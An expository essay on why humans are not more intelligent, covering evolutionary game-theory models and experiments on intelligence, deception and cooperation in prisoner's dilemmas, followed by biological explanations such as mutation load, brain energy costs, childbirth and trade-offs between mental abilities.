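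The cooperative population is stable only if the intelligence needed to deceive people lowers a player's payoff enough. In the cap swap, a deceiver gets 7 instead of 6. Suppose being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and lets her deceive a level 1 player half of the time. A level 2 mutant then averages 6 + 0.5 − 0.3, or 6.2, and spreads. If level 2 lowers her payoff by 0.6 instead, she averages 5.9 and disappears. In general, for every level above 1, the gain from defecting multiplied by the chance of success must not exceed the payoff lost by being at that level.

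Heller and Mohlin found that if this condition fails, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population. They suggest that the population might then cycle between naive cooperators and a mixture of cognitive levels that cooperates less. Deception that requires few resources therefore removes the upper limit on ability, but ability doesn't necessarily keep rising.

The condition doesn't depend on how much the victim loses. It is the same for the cap swap and for Dai's payoffs, because defecting against a cooperator gains 1 in both. In Dai's model, by contrast, ordinary players exclude smart ones because they lose so much when betrayed.

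The result also relies on undeceived players always seeing each other's preferences. If they see them only sometimes, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population, however heavily the model penalises deception, so the ceiling in this model is fragile. The ceiling may also apply only to cunning. Heller and Mohlin suggest, as one interpretation of the penalty, that people who develop their skill at deception have less capacity left for other skills. Selection against deception could then leave people better at those other skills.

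Competition can sustain intelligence that benefits nobody overall. Suppose the winner of a round of rock-paper-scissors gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. Level 2 players always beat level 1 players but have 1 point deducted each round for their extra intelligence, and the deduction for level 3 is too large to be worthwhile. If 90 per cent of players are at level 2 and the rest are at level 1, level 2 players win 0.1 points a round on average, which the deduction reduces to −0.9. Level 1 players have no deduction but lose 0.9 points a round on average, so they do equally badly. This mixture is stable, although everyone would average 0 if all players were at level 1.

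### Thinking about what others think

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked why people don't reason further about each other's thoughts. Theory of mind is the ability to understand and predict others by attributing beliefs and desires to them. In their model, a level 0 player learns only how often the other player makes each choice. A level 1 player assumes the other is at level 0 and works out what that player must have learned. A level 2 player assumes the other is at either level 0 or level 1 and has to find out which. The highest level in the simulations was 4, and no level carried a biological penalty.

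In a competitive game, hide and seek, the player at the higher level always won on average. Her advantage shrank as the gap between the levels widened, because a more complicated reasoner has more possibilities to distinguish and predicts less accurately. Selection still eliminated level 0 first, then level 1 and so on, until everyone was at level 4. The simulations therefore show no sign of a ceiling on intelligence in competition, at least up to that level.

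The other game was the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different place. Players lost nothing by being paired with someone more sophisticated, because being predictable helps when the other person wants to end up in the same place as you. Level 1 players did best of all when their partners were at higher levels. But two level 1 players did badly together, as did two level 0 players.

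Two level 2 players coordinated by misjudging each other. One came to believe that her partner was at level 0, while the other thought her partner was at level 1. They then behaved like a pair with different levels. Levels above 2 brought no further advantage, and selection led to a stable mixture of levels 1 and 2.

Devaine and colleagues conclude that limited theory of mind doesn't need a biological explanation, and their simulations show that such limits can evolve without one. But the limits evolved in a coordination game, where the less sophisticated partner isn't a victim, and neither of the games they studied is a prisoner's dilemma.

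The centipede game is closer to one. Two players take turns, and at each turn a player either takes most of a sum of money, which ends the game, or lets the sum double and passes the decision to the other. In one version the sum starts at 0.5 and the taker gets 80 per cent. The first player could take 0.4 at once and leave 0.1, but if each player passes once, she can take 1.6 at the third step and leave 0.4. Players who reason backwards from the last step take the money immediately, for the same reason that they defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

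In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024), players inherit a belief about when others will take the money and a number of steps of reasoning. For example, Alice believes that an unreflective player would take the money at step 3. A partner who reasons one step ahead would therefore take it at step 2, so Alice, who reasons two steps ahead, takes it at step 1. More reasoning makes her stop earlier, which can leave both players with less money.

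The simulated players sometimes made errors at each stage of reasoning. Under many conditions, populations evolved a mixture of reasoning depths, and limited reasoning was common. Players also tended to overestimate how long others would wait, so games often ended around halfway, as they do in experiments. More frequent errors favoured shallower reasoning, and stronger selection favoured deeper reasoning. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate and the strength of selection that best matched the experiments, so the match is weak evidence that human reasoning evolved this way.

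Foresight about when a relationship will end creates a similar problem. Suppose everyone playing the cap swap learns one round in advance that a relationship is ending, and defects in the last round. A mutant who learns this two rounds in advance defects one round earlier and gets 7 in that round instead of 6. Once everyone can look two rounds ahead, a mutant who can look three rounds ahead also gains 1. Each extra round of foresight benefits the first person to have it, but once everyone has it, each person loses 4.

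Nothing in this example limits foresight, because players cannot see how far ahead their partners look. Heller and Mohlin cite Yuval Heller's *Three steps ahead* (2015) among a group of models of strategic sophistication. They say that their own results, like these papers, show how different degrees of sophistication can coexist.

The limits could also come from outside the games. *Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017) describes the hypothesis that a species' general cognitive capacity mostly determines how sophisticated its theory of mind can become. If so, deeper reasoning about others might not evolve even where social life favours it.

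### What is different in Dai's game?

The prisoner's dilemma, the game Dai used, often gives the least support for a ceiling on intelligence. Payoff sensitivity usually rises without limit in this game, even as everyone's payoff falls. In Bear and Rand's model, too, easier deliberation spreads although it eventually leaves everyone worse off. Deception stops evolving only if it is burdensome enough and people can reliably see each other's preferences.

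Dai's payoffs don't explain why his conclusion is different. When halved, they are 1 for mutual cooperation, −5 for cooperating alone, 1.5 for defecting alone and 0 for mutual defection. With these payoffs in Couto and colleagues' basic model, a slightly more sensitive mutant always earns more than the rest, so sensitivity again rises without limit. But players in that model have no reputations to protect. When Couto and colleagues let players choose between tit for tat and permanent defection in a repeated game, sensitivity could rise indefinitely, settle at a finite value or split the population into groups with different sensitivities, depending on how much players valued the future.

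A more important difference is what players know about their partners. Dai's ordinary players recognise a smart player before she has done anything. Couto and colleagues' learners respond only to a partner's latest choice, and McNally and colleagues' networks respond only to payoffs from earlier rounds, so neither can refuse a partner for being clever.

Heller and Mohlin also considered players whose preferences depend on the partner's type, including the partner's cognitive level. This is closer to Dai's game, but it doesn't always favour the less able. Suppose everyone in the cap swap has a cognitive level that reduces their payoff by 3, cooperates with others at that level and defects against everyone else. Each player gets 6 − 3, or 3. A mutant at level 1 avoids this reduction but gets only 2, because nobody cooperates with him. The population can be stable if deceiving its members lowers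 a player's payoff enough. So discrimination can either maintain an ability or suppress it, depending on whom players exclude.

Dai's ordinary players also have to stop cooperating with smart ones at the right time. Suppose smart players pass on their ability, everyone's number of children is proportional to their average payoff, and the discount factor is 0.9. Smart players start at 1 per cent of the population. Under strategy A, where ordinary players still cooperate with them, their share reaches about 16 per cent after nine generations, which is above the 13 per cent at which strategy A breaks down. If everyone then switches to strategy B and shuns them, their share falls to about 2 per cent in a single generation, and the few who remain earn nothing.

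Dai's model also assumes that players can foresee either all private rounds or none, but inherited abilities often improve in small steps. Suppose a mutant among ordinary players foresees only one private round in ten and defects in those. Her partners still average 1.4, much better than the 0 they would get by refusing to deal with her. She averages 2.05, so her ability spreads, and once everyone has it they all average 1.9.

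A second mutant might then foresee two private rounds in ten, including the ones that everybody else foresees. Her partners average 1.3, so they too are better off dealing with her. The same is true of every further step of this size. At the last step, a mutant foresees all private rounds while everyone else foresees nine in ten, and her partners still average 0.5. The population can therefore go from no foresight to complete foresight without anyone having a good reason to exclude a slightly more able neighbour, although everyone's average payoff falls from 2 to 1. Ordinary partners would have preferred to avoid the first mutant only if she had foreseen more than a third of all private rounds in a single step.

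## Do more intelligent people cooperate less?

Dai's smart players cooperate only when defecting could harm them later. People who score well on intelligence tests may behave similarly. In one small experiment, they defected more than lower scorers against a stranger they would never meet again, but in several larger ones, they cooperated more than lower scorers when they played the same partner repeatedly.

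### Meeting a stranger once

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), Kanazawa and Fontaine had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play a single prisoner's dilemma. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. The players sat in separate rooms and never met. After choosing, they had 20 minutes to solve 33 puzzles from the website of Mensa Germany, part of a society for people with high IQ scores. The puzzles resemble the Raven test, in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern.

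In the lower-scoring half of players, 53 per cent cooperated, compared with 37 per cent in the higher-scoring half. Kanazawa and Fontaine estimated that each additional IQ point reduced the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) by about 4 per cent.

This estimate is very imprecise because the sample was so small. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about 8 per cent per point. Of the 30 higher scorers, 11 cooperated, about five fewer than if they had cooperated at the lower scorers' rate. Among those 30, a higher score made no detectable difference. Mensa publishes no table for converting the puzzle scores to IQ, so Kanazawa and Fontaine used figures for graduates who had taken a different test. The 4 per cent estimate therefore depends on how closely these students resembled those graduates.

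Their explanation is close to Dai's idea. They argue that our ancestors' neighbours could nearly always find out who had cheated, so the human brain has trouble with anonymous meetings, and more intelligent people are better at grasping that nobody will ever know. To test this, they showed some players a recording of a young man who seemed to be playing the same game and occasionally looked up at the camera. Although he couldn't see them, 56 per cent of these players cooperated, compared with 35 per cent of those facing a blank screen. Only the lower-scoring half seemed to respond to him. If that is right, those players resemble Dai's ordinary players, who cooperate in private because they can't tell that it is private. But the sample was too small to establish that the two halves differed.

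Defectors did well in this experiment. About 31 of the 68 players cooperated, so a player with a randomly chosen partner could expect 2.8 points from defecting and only 1.4 from cooperating. People who cooperate without calculating may win trust when others can watch them decide, but players here couldn't watch each other. They also couldn't avoid the higher scorers, because nobody knew who the higher scorers were.

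Other studies of people who meet only once had different results. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) used a version of the game in which one player moves first and the other responds. According to Kanazawa and Fontaine, more intelligent first movers cooperated more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for willingness to take risks. More intelligent second movers gave more to partners who had been generous and less to partners who had not.

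Kanazawa and Fontaine also mention a study of Chinese children that found intelligence made no difference in three standard games about sharing. In another study, people who gave more than their fair share to a common fund were more intelligent than those who gave their share or less. Kanazawa and Fontaine doubt that this result applies to a single prisoner's dilemma, because the participants had first watched others narrowly miss the group's target twice. Even so, their own experiment is weak evidence that intelligent people generally defect more against strangers.

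### Meeting the same person repeatedly

In 2008 the economist Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But he compared universities, not individual students. Students at universities with high scores may also be richer or know each other better, and either could affect how much they cooperate.

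In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) avoided this problem by sorting students at a single university, Warwick. The students took a Raven test and came back two days later to play with others who had similar scores. Almost none of them knew that the test had decided their group. If both players cooperated, they got 48 units each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the partner got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner. Otherwise everyone got a new partner.

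At first the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. As the session went on, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones. Personality mattered less. Groups of more agreeable or more conscientious students behaved differently at first, but the differences faded.

The higher scorers weren't simply kinder. In a questionnaire afterwards, they were no more likely than the lower scorers to say they cooperated because it was right or made them feel good. When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little in all but one session.

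Cooperation is riskier in the shorter game. Suppose some partners always defect and the rest cooperate until the other player defects. A player then does better by cooperating at the start if at least 16 per cent of partners are cooperative in the longer game, or at least 38 per cent in the shorter one. The higher scorers seem to have cooperated when they could expect to gain from it, as Dai's smart players do in published rounds.

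### How small mistakes add up

In the longer game, a player who defects against a partner who never forgives gains 2 units immediately, earning 50 instead of 48, but loses an average of 69 later. A player who compares the gain with the loss will cooperate, but one who thinks only about the current round has a reason to defect.

Proto and colleagues compare this lapse to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. In one test, people see pairs of letters and numbers and read out any letter on the right. When a minus sign appears, they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores more often keep reading from the right, even though they can state the rule when asked.

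The Warwick students' behaviour fits this account. Lower scorers were more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. In games where defecting brings no immediate gain, the gap between the groups mostly disappeared. In a repeated stag hunt, for instance, nobody can gain by abandoning a successful hunt, and both groups soon learned to hunt the stag and kept doing so. In a repeated battle of the sexes, both learned to take turns, although the higher scorers were slightly faster. When Proto and colleagues changed the payoffs so that players could gain briefly by breaking a compromise, the higher scorers were again better at keeping to it.

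Proto and colleagues model mistakes with the formula that Couto and colleagues used for payoff sensitivity. In their model, the sensitivity, λ, is larger for more intelligent players, and they count the loss from a wrong choice over the whole relationship. If a wrong choice loses 10 units, a player with λ = 0.1 makes it 27 per cent of the time, and a player with λ = 0.4 makes it about 2 per cent of the time.

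In Couto and colleagues' model, greater sensitivity usually reduces cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because learners compare only the current round's payoffs. Proto and colleagues' players also consider later gains and losses, so those who choose more accurately cooperate more. Whether greater accuracy helps cooperation therefore depends on how far ahead people look.

Small differences in accuracy can have large effects because one mistake may end a good relationship. If each partner defects by mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, a pair has a 60 per cent chance of completing five rounds without a mistake. If each does so in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance is 90 per cent. Players also learn from previous partners what to expect of new ones, so in a group where many relationships have broken down, players become less willing to start new relationships by cooperating.

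### Who gains when abilities are mixed?

In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) repeated the experiment with 214 students in Heidelberg. About half played with people who had similar scores, and the others played in mixed groups.

Over the first 20 relationships, the lower-scoring groups cooperated 22 percentage points less often than the mixed groups and earned 5.6 units less per round. The higher-scoring groups cooperated 10 points more often than the mixed groups and earned 2.5 units more. After that, the higher-scoring groups' lead was no longer statistically significant, but the lower-scoring groups remained just as far behind. Mixing therefore helped the lower scorers more than it hurt the higher scorers, and raised average earnings.

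Lower scorers seem to have learned from their partners. Proto and colleagues estimated which strategy best matched each student's choices. Permanent defection was the best match 29 per cent of the time when lower scorers played among themselves, compared with 13 per cent in mixed groups. Lower scorers also made fewer mistakes in mixed groups. Mistakes from simply choosing the wrong move fell from about 7 to 4 per cent of choices, while mistakes from losing track of what a strategy requires changed little.

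In mixed groups, higher scorers became less likely to cooperate after a partner had defected against them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players choose between permanent defection, tit for tat, and cooperating until the first defection. When mistakes are rare, forgiving one can usually restore a profitable relationship. As mistakes become more frequent, forgiveness brings less benefit and harsher strategies spread. If players lose track of their strategy half the time, only permanent defection survives.

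So the higher scorers did lose something in mixed groups, but because their partners made mistakes rather than for Dai's reason, that their partners distrusted them.

Natural selection depends more on how individuals do compared with others in the same population. Proto and colleagues also ran mixed sessions at Warwick, where higher scorers cooperated more than lower scorers and earned more, though the difference in earnings had mostly disappeared by the end. The two groups' earnings rose together, so the higher scorers don't seem to have profited by exploiting the others. If earnings stood for surviving children, intelligence and cooperation would spread together in such a population.

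### Does a shorter memory help?

One experiment seems to suggest that too much memory can make people cooperate less, even though better working memory should help them cooperate if it reduces mistakes. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students in Beijing play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a new anonymous partner in each round. Depending on the group, the screen showed what the two players had done in their last one, two, three or four meetings, or showed nothing.

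Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent among students who saw no record, but eventually rose above 50 per cent among those who saw a record of any length. It was highest, at about 60 per cent, among students who saw two meetings. But the difference was significant only when they were compared with students who saw none or four, so it isn't clear that seeing two meetings leads to more cooperation than seeing one or three.

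Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record of mutual cooperation makes people less likely to betray a partner. But people react more strongly to a past defection than to past cooperation, and a longer record keeps old defections in view. In their model, someone who sees *L* past meetings, in *n* of which the partner cooperated, will cooperate with probability

(*n*/*L*)^(α*L*) × (1 − σ^*L*),

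where α is about 0.097 and σ about 0.30. If the partner has always cooperated, the probability is 70 per cent after one meeting, 91 per cent after two and 99 per cent after four. If the partner has cooperated half of the time, it falls from 80 per cent with two meetings on record to 76 per cent with four. Ma and colleagues chose α and σ to fit the cooperation rates they had observed, so the model's good fit is only weak support for it.

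They suggest this could help explain why human working memory is so limited. A person with more of it would find it harder to build cooperative relationships and would leave fewer descendants. That would be a social disadvantage of intelligence like the one Dai proposed, but it wouldn't require anyone to know who had the better memory.

The experiment doesn't test this suggestion, because all eight players in a group saw records of the same length. It compares groups, while the evolutionary argument is about an individual who remembers more than the people around her. In Ma and colleagues' game, a player gets 1 point each round, loses 1 if she cooperates and gains 2 if her partner does. The group therefore earns more when cooperation rises, but an individual gains by cooperating only if it makes her partners cooperate more in future.

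A better test would let one player see four past meetings while the other seven saw two. If the others didn't know about her longer record, she could ignore the older meetings and do as well as they did. She would do worse only if she couldn't help holding old defections against them. Real people may well do this, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

The students also had nothing to memorise, since the record was on the screen. Ma and colleagues varied how much information people had, not the mental capacity that Proto and colleagues link to mistakes. In Neyman's theorem, a limit on memory helps by preventing players from counting to the last round. It didn't help in that way here, because the students didn't know when the game would end.

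### Are economists less cooperative?

Several well-known experiments bear on Hanson's remark that economists are probably less trustworthy than other people. In *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981), Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people tokens that they could keep or put into a common fund. Economics graduate students contributed about 20 per cent of their tokens, while other people contributed about half. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that about 60 per cent of economics students defected in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 39 per cent of other students.

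These differences don't show that studying economics makes people selfish, because people who care less about others may be more likely to choose it. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier looked into this at the University of Zurich, where students decide each term whether to give money to two funds for students in need. Business students gave less often than others, but the gap was already there when they arrived and did not grow during their studies.

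Even if the training has an effect, it differs from the effect of intelligence. Someone who has learned that defection is the best choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma may defect without being any cleverer than before. Proto and colleagues avoided this complication at Warwick by recruiting mostly students who didn't study economics and had taken no courses in game theory. Hanson's argument also depends on others being wary of economists, but these studies measured only how economists themselves behaved.

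### When players know who is more able

In most of these experiments, players knew nothing about each other's ability, so they had no reason to treat able partners differently. For *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2024), Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave 100 students in Heidelberg and Frankfurt a Raven test, then had them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the Warwick experiment. In some sessions, a line on the screen showed each player their own score and roughly where their partner's score lay.

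In Dai's game, the less able players stop cooperating when they recognise a more able one. In this experiment, the change was clearest among the more able players, who opened with cooperation about 12 percentage points less often if they knew they had scored higher than their partner than similar players without this information. Players who knew they had scored lower may also have become more cautious, but the evidence is weak. Both groups cooperated less when the difference in scores was large.

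This change hurt the less able most. In the first round of each relationship, they earned 2.3 units less on average than they would have without the information, while the more able earned about the same either way. Lambrecht and colleagues think that the more able players didn't trust their partners to understand the long-term benefits of cooperating. Some of the less able may even have become more trusting. In the second half of the session, an estimated 24 per cent of them followed a strategy of always cooperating when players had the information, compared with 2 per cent when they didn't.

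The result doesn't refute Dai, because a high score didn't let players cheat safely. Their partners saw every move and could respond in the next round. Lambrecht and colleagues also never told the students that the puzzles measured intelligence, so they may not have thought of high scorers as cunning.

Another 330 students played a repeated battle of the sexes, in which the effect of showing the scores depended on the payoffs. In one version, when the two players met at one player's favourite place, that player got 48 units and the other got 25. With the scores on screen, more able players insisted on their favourite more often, and the less able got theirs about 6 percentage points less often. But when the smaller payoff was only 12, the less able got their favourite about 5 percentage points more often with the scores on screen than without, and they earned more. Lambrecht and colleagues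 suggest that the more able stopped insisting because they expected more resistance. As in Schelling's bargaining examples, the player who seems less likely to give in can have the advantage, even over a more intelligent player.

A 2009 study of the centipede game by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij comes closer to Dai's prediction. According to Lambrecht and colleagues, people played closer to theory, which in this game means taking the money sooner, when they faced professional chess players than when they faced each other. A reputation for thinking ahead can therefore make a partner less willing to wait, which may leave both players with a smaller sum to share. But chess players may themselves take the money early, so it is hard to say how much they lose by being recognised.

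### An experiment with private rounds

Dai's smart players know in advance which choices will remain private. Intelligence gave none of the players in these experiments that advantage. An experiment could give people this knowledge directly, without measuring their intelligence.

Suppose 20 people play a prisoner's dilemma with Dai's payoffs. They change partners after every round, and each time there is a 90 per cent chance that the game continues. Half of the outcomes go on the players' public records. Players can see a partner's record but not who the partner is, so they can't later retaliate against someone who defected. A lottery picks four players who learn before each choice whether the outcome will go on record. Because they are picked by chance, any difference in their earnings must come from this knowledge or from how others respond to it.

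In one version, nobody can tell who the four informed players are, and in another they wear badges that identify them. If players use the strategies that Dai compared, then without badges the informed players should earn more than the others. With badges, the others should refuse to cooperate with them, and the informed players should earn less. If they still earned more with badges, Dai's mechanism would have failed under conditions chosen to suit it.

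The ordinary players might not agree to exclude anyone. Letting them talk before the game in some sessions would test Dai's claim that they would choose exclusion together. Changing the payoff for cooperating alone from −10 to −1 would test whether exclusion depends on how much a player loses when betrayed, as it does in the model.

Another version could give badges to people with high Raven scores, who would have no special knowledge of the private rounds. If others cooperated less with them too, people would be treating intelligence itself as a sign that someone can cheat safely. Dai's explanation of human evolution depends on this reaction, because our ancestors could see that a neighbour was clever but not what she knew.

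## What else could explain why humans are not more intelligent?

Even if people cooperate less with neighbours who seem clever, that distrust might have had little effect on how intelligent humans became. Biologists have quantified some of the bodily disadvantages that Hanson mentioned in his reply to Dai.

Dai's puzzle contains two questions: why people still differ in intelligence if selection has long favoured more of it, and why the average isn't higher. Harmful mutations explain the differences fairly well, but they only partly explain why the average isn't higher.

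### Why people still differ

Every child is born with a few dozen new mutations, small changes in DNA that neither parent inherited. Most have no effect. Those that do are more likely to damage a working gene than to improve it. Because thousands of genes are active in the brain, many mutations can make the brain work slightly worse.

Selection removes such mutations slowly if each does little harm. Suppose mutation damages a gene at a rate of *u* per copy per generation, and each damaged copy reduces its carrier's number of surviving children by a fraction *s*. Damaged copies then accumulate until selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them, which happens when they make up about *u*/*s* of all copies. If *u* is 1 in 100,000 and *s* is 0.5 per cent, about 0.2 per cent of copies are damaged.

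One gene like this hardly matters, but suppose there are 5,000 of them. Each person has two copies of each gene and carries about 20 damaged copies on average, though some people carry 12 and others 28. If each damaged copy takes 2 points off an IQ score, these differences alone give the scores a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

In this example, more intelligent people have more children in every generation. Someone with 16 damaged copies has about 2 per cent more children than someone with 20. But average intelligence never rises, because in each generation mutation adds 0.1 damaged copies per person and selection removes 0.1. Differences in intelligence can therefore persist even though selection always favours more of it, and this explanation doesn't require people to distrust one another.

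W. David Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence and personality*, estimated from Scottish families that more than half of the inherited differences in intelligence come from variants that surveys of common DNA differences miss. Common variants with tiny effects account for the rest. The missed variants would include rare harmful mutations, but the estimate doesn't show that most of the missed variants are harmful.

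Mutation also lowers the average. In the example, a person with no damaged copies would score 40 points above the mean, but only about two people in a billion would have none. Mutation can't explain why even a brain unaffected by these mutations isn't better still. Either something must stop selection from favouring larger or better brains, or there must be no further improvements for selection to act on.

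### The energy a brain uses

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy (Freiberger, 2012, *Does it pay to be clever?*). If energy use rose in proportion to size, a brain 10 per cent larger would raise a person's energy needs by 2 per cent, or 40 calories a day for someone who eats 2,000. An apple provides more than that, but a person who has to find the extra food every day, including in a famine, may end up with fewer surviving children.

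The brain's demand for energy is heaviest at the start of life. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) write that the brain accounts for 60 per cent of a newborn's metabolism, so mother and child compete for food. They also point to bats that hunt in open spaces, which have relatively small brains. Finding prey there takes little cognitive skill, but flying takes a lot of energy. In *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) partly attribute the smaller brains of rodents at high elevations to competition for energy between organs that use a lot of it.

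Under this explanation, intelligence can be extremely useful overall, as Dai thought, even though a little more of it wouldn't be worth the extra food. Brains stop evolving to be larger when the food needed for a further small increase would reduce the number of surviving children by as much as the added intelligence would raise it.

But energy explains the size of the brain better than it explains intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans at about 0.33, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts it at about 0.4. Size would then account for only 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability between people. Some birds whose brains weigh less than 10 grams use tools and predict what other birds will do. So selection might have been able to improve how the human brain works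 without making it larger, and energy doesn't explain why it didn't.

The food supply isn't fixed either. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* (Arold, 2021) lists many ways an animal can get more energy, such as eating nuts and meat, grinding or fermenting food, and hunting in groups. A cleverer animal is better at most of them, so a larger brain can help supply the extra energy it needs.

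### Birth and childhood

Babies with large heads are also harder to give birth to. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described what he called the obstetrical dilemma, in which walking upright favours narrow hips but a large-brained baby needs a wide birth canal. On this view, human babies are born early and helpless because they would otherwise get stuck.

Holly Dunsworth and colleagues disputed this in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012). They argued that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs nearly as much energy as its mother can supply, and that human pregnancies aren't short for a primate of our size. A human baby born with its brain growth as complete as a newborn chimpanzee's would need a birth canal only about three centimetres wider. Anna Warrener and colleagues measured the energy people used to walk and run, and reported in 2015 that those with wider hips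 used no more. Wider hips may have other drawbacks, such as weaker support for the organs above them. If Dunsworth and colleagues are right, difficult births are more a part of the energy explanation than a separate limit.

The size of the head at birth needn't limit the size of the adult brain, since most of the human brain's growth happens after birth. But growing up then takes longer. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) describes the proposal that a child's brain uses so much energy that the rest of the body has to grow slowly. The brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the body is mature. Because human growth prioritizes the brain in a way that other apes' growth doesn't, human children stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer.

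As a rough estimate, if 2 per cent of older children die each year, lengthening childhood by five years would mean almost 10 per cent fewer of them reach adulthood. Those who survived would need about 11 per cent more surviving children of their own to make up for it. They could do so if they used the extra years to learn skills that later helped them feed larger families, so a long childhood alone doesn't show that selection for intelligence had reached a limit.

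### Trade-offs between mental abilities

Greater intelligence might also make a brain worse at something else. In *Why aren't we smarter already*, the psychologists Hills and Hertwig (2011) criticise the assumption that more of a mental ability is always better. One of their examples is NMDA receptors, molecules on nerve cells that help form memories. Seemingly trivial changes that produce more of them in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, would improve memory. Hills and Hertwig ask why natural populations don't already have these changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* compares the problem to height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high.

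Hills and Hertwig distinguish two ways in which more of an ability can be worse. Too much of it can impair the task it serves, as when someone concentrates so hard on the car in front that she misses the cyclist beside her. Getting better at one task can also make a person worse at another. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, for example, that a brain better at mathematics and reading might have less room for processing smells, planning movements or finding the way home, which were more useful to our ancestors.

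Mental abilities could compete for space in the brain even though people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Differences in overall condition can hide such a trade-off. Rich families tend to have both larger houses and better cars, although every family that spends more on its house has less left for a car. Similarly, people with fewer harmful mutations could be better at everything, even if selection couldn't improve one ability without giving up some of another.

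The trade-off explanation is therefore hard to test by comparing people. It is more convincing when researchers can change one ability and measure the effect on the others.

### Why haven't we already evolved to be that way?

Bostrom and Sandberg turned the puzzle into a test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, for proposed enhancements such as a drug or genetic change to improve memory. If the change would be an improvement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Someone who can't answer should suspect a hidden drawback.

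They allow three kinds of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs.** The change would have been harmful in the past but isn't now. Most people in rich countries have plenty to eat, surgeons can deliver large-headed babies by caesarean section, and a long childhood is much safer than it was. A brain that burned more calories would have been a burden to a hunter-gatherer, but many people today would welcome one.
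- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Selection can only spread variants that happen to arise, whereas an engineer can start from a goal and work backwards. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often produced by primitive means what engineers still can't.
- **Different values.** Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people want other things. They may reasonably want to understand music or physics better even if it never brings them another child.

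A drug that reduced the need for sleep would be harder to justify. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could make up for less sleep by eating more. But sleep has other functions that nobody understands well, and losing those could do harm.

The test doesn't show which answer is true, and it is easy to think of a plausible one after the fact. Under the test, the social disadvantage of intelligence that Dai proposes would be another trade-off, and it may have changed too. If villagers shunned clever neighbours because so many dealings left no record, contracts, receipts and courts could have made the same neighbours safe to deal with. Someone considering an enhancement would also have to consider how others would treat her if they knew, which an ordinary drug trial wouldn't measure.

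### An energy budget for the human brain

Most research on brain evolution looks for correlations across species, and many recent results favour food over social life as the explanation for brain size. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that diet in particular was consistently correlated with brain size in primates, but also found some support for social explanations. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* found that the distance a species travels each day predicted the size of the whole brain more strongly than population density did. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) found effects of social bonds and territories among 1,886 bird species, but they were the opposite of what we would expect if complex social lives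 selected for larger brains.

Correlations like these can't show whether larger groups favour larger brains or larger brains make it possible to live in larger groups. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) therefore presents a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms.

The model includes only females. It divides each female's body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else, all of which need energy for growth and maintenance. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. Her genes determine how she divides energy between the three tissues at each age. Mutations spread if they lead to more offspring over a lifetime, until no rare mutant can have more offspring than everyone else.

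In the model, a female gets energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. In ecological challenges she works alone against nature, for instance to find food, and in cooperative ones she works with a partner of the same age. She can also compete alone against one other individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the share of each kind and looked for the mixture that produced human-sized brains and bodies.

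How often she succeeds depends on her competence, *c*, and the difficulty of the challenge, *d*:

success = *c*/(*c* + *d*).

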